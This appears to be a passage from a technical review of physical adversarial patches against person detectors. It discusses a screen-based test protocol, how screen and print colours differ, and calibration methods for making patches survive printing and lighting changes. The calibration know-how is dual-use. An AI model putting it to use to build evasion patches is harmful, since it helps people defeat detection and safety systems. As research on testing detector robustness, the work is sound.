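Comparing printed patches means swapping them by hand, and the wearer never stands in quite the same way twice. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* proposes a protocol that removes these differences. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, the researchers placed a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. The screen showed one patch after another while everything else stayed in place. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres, at angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° above or below, then took the detector's highest score in each frame and averaged these scores. They used a black screen and a patch of random noise as controls.

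The controls were necessary because the detector found the cut-outs less reliably from further away even without a patch. Measured against this baseline, patches built from larger blocks of colour mostly did better than AdvPatch, the 2019 patch that Wei and colleagues had also tested. But the scores jumped at some distances, and the researchers suspect that losses in imaging and the room's lighting were the cause.

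A screen is well suited to comparing the shapes and sizes of patterns, which was the purpose here, but much less suited to comparing colours, because it emits light while a print reflects it. If the lamp dims by half, the print sends half as much light to the camera, while the screen sends nearly as much as before. Many screens reach 300 candelas per square metre, compared with about 25 for white paper under 100 lux, so the bright parts of a patch on a screen could clip when the exposure is set for the person.

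White balance adds a further difference. Suppose a screen shows the orange square in a room with the warm lamp (1, 0.6, 0.3), and the camera corrects for the lamp with gains of (0.6, 1, 2):

| Orange square | Light towards the camera | Colour in the finished file |
|---|---|---|
| Print | (0.604, 0.080, 0.010) | (0.64, 0.31, 0.15) |
| Screen | (0.604, 0.133, 0.033) | (0.64, 0.40, 0.29) |

The white-balance gains return the print to a darker version of its true orange. The screen never took on the lamp's tint, so the same gains turn its orange dull brown. For this reason, a patch could fail on the screen and work in print, or the reverse.

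Screens also avoid the printer's limits, so the researchers optimised their own patches without the non-printability score. They made a version of AdvPatch without the score too. In the digital test it was weaker than the original, leaving the detector with an average precision of 45% instead of 25%. More freedom in colour should have allowed a patch at least as strong, so the difference is probably due to chance in the optimisation.

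The study did not test the same patches on both screen and paper. Printing three or four of them, fixing each in turn to the front of the screen and filming from the same positions would show whether the ranking holds. Without that test, a good result on a screen is evidence that a patch works when filmed from different distances and angles, but not that it works when printed.

### When the printer, the light or the camera changes

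The methods need very different amounts of real data, and the ones that capture more of the scene are usually more expensive to update:

| Method | Real data needed | What it corrects | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and offsets | A few greys | Brightness, contrast, overall tint | Photograph the greys again |
| Matrix | A dozen or more colours | Also leakage between channels | Photograph the chart again |
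| Small network | A hundred or more colours | Also curves and gamut limits | Photograph the chart and retrain |
| Image-to-image network | 100 to 200 printed pictures in the studies above | Also blur, grain and edges | Capture the pictures again and retrain |
| Projector loop | A photograph at every step, for every placement | All steady errors in one scene | Run the whole loop again |
| Screen test | A recording of each patch from each position | Nothing, as it only measures | Record again; a change of printer has no effect |

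For the maps and the image-to-image networks, a new printer also means new prints.

An outdated calibration map can be less accurate than no map. In the one-channel example, a file value of 0.5 photographs as 0.45. If the light doubles and the exposure stays fixed, it photographs as 0.62. The old map is then off by 0.17, while a simulation without a map is off by only 0.12. If the light halves instead, the value photographs as 0.32, and the old map is still more accurate than no map.

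A single photograph of a chart combines the effects of the printer, the light and the camera, so a tester who changes the lamp has to repeat the whole calibration. A tester who measures the print separately, as Shrestha and colleagues did with a scanner, can keep the printer's part and replace only the rest. If the change of lamp is modest, a photograph of a grey card provides most of the rest as three new gains in linear values. This method is less exact than photographing the chart again under the new lamp, because the scanner has its own light and filters.

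Calibration also corrects only the average error. If five prints of the orange square come out slightly different, the map corrects their average but not the variation between them. The tester can measure that variation by printing the chart several times, then use it to set how widely EOT varies the colours around the calibrated value. With the average error removed, that range could probably be narrower than the 0.7 to 1.3 that Athalye and colleagues used for their turtle.
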